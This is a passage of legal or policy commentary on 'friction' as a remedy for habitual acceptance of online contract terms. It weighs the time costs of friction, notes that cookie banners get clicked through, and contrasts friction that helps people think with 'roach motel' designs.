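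Friction is the alternative that most directly addresses the harm Frischmann and Selinger care about most, because it acts on the habit. Using it doesn't depend on proving bad intent, concealment or a wrong decision. For example, a contract rule might require a company to show that a customer had understood an important term before a court would enforce it against her. Companies would then have a reason to write fewer and shorter terms.

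The obvious drawback of friction is that it takes time. If the woman who encounters 100 online contracts a year had to wait 30 seconds before accepting each one, she would lose 50 minutes a year. For 100 million people that comes to more than 80 million hours, and many of them would spend the wait looking at something else. People can also get used to clicking through the friction itself. Many users dismiss Europe's cookie banners, which were supposed to give them a choice about tracking, without reading them. This is the kind of automatic response that Frischmann and Selinger want to prevent.

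Friction is therefore more promising where it is rare and the decision is unusual. A family might pay attention if their television asked them one question before turning on its microphone, but probably not if every news site asked a similar question. A law would also have to distinguish friction that helps people think from friction that wears them down, since the roach motel, a design that makes a service hard to leave, works by making people click through extra pages. The law could reasonably require an extra step to turn the microphone on and require that it turn off immediately.
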